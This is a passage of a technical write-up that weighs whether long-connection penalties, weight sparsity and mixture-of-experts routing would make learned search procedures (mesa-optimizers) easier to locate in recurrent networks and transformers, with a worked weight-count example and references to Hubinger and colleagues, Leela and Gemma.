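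A penalty on long connections would probably bring the evaluation and selection steps closer together, since they constantly exchange information. That would make them easier to find. In a transformer, however, the plans could still pass between layers through the residual connections, which the penalty doesn't affect.

The effect of weight sparsity probably depends on whether the network can reuse its weights. Suppose one step of a search takes 500 nonzero weights and the task needs ten steps, while a heuristic takes 20 weights but covers only one kind of situation. A recurrent network can run the same 500 weights ten times, so a search takes fewer weights than separate heuristics once there are more than 25 kinds of situation. A transformer needs ten copies, or 5,000 weights, so the threshold is 250. On the same task, a limit on nonzero weights could therefore favour a compact search in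 a recurrent network but a collection of heuristics in a transformer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that pressure towards simple solutions favours mesa-optimizers, but this is less certain for transformers.

Specialised experts could make a search easier to find if the router sent the tokens that require the search to a few experts. But load balancing discourages reserving an expert for a rare task, so these experts would probably process unrelated text too. A search with several steps would also need experts in several layers. The attention heads that move information between those steps would remain outside the experts, and such heads were an important part of the mechanism in both Leela and Gemma.
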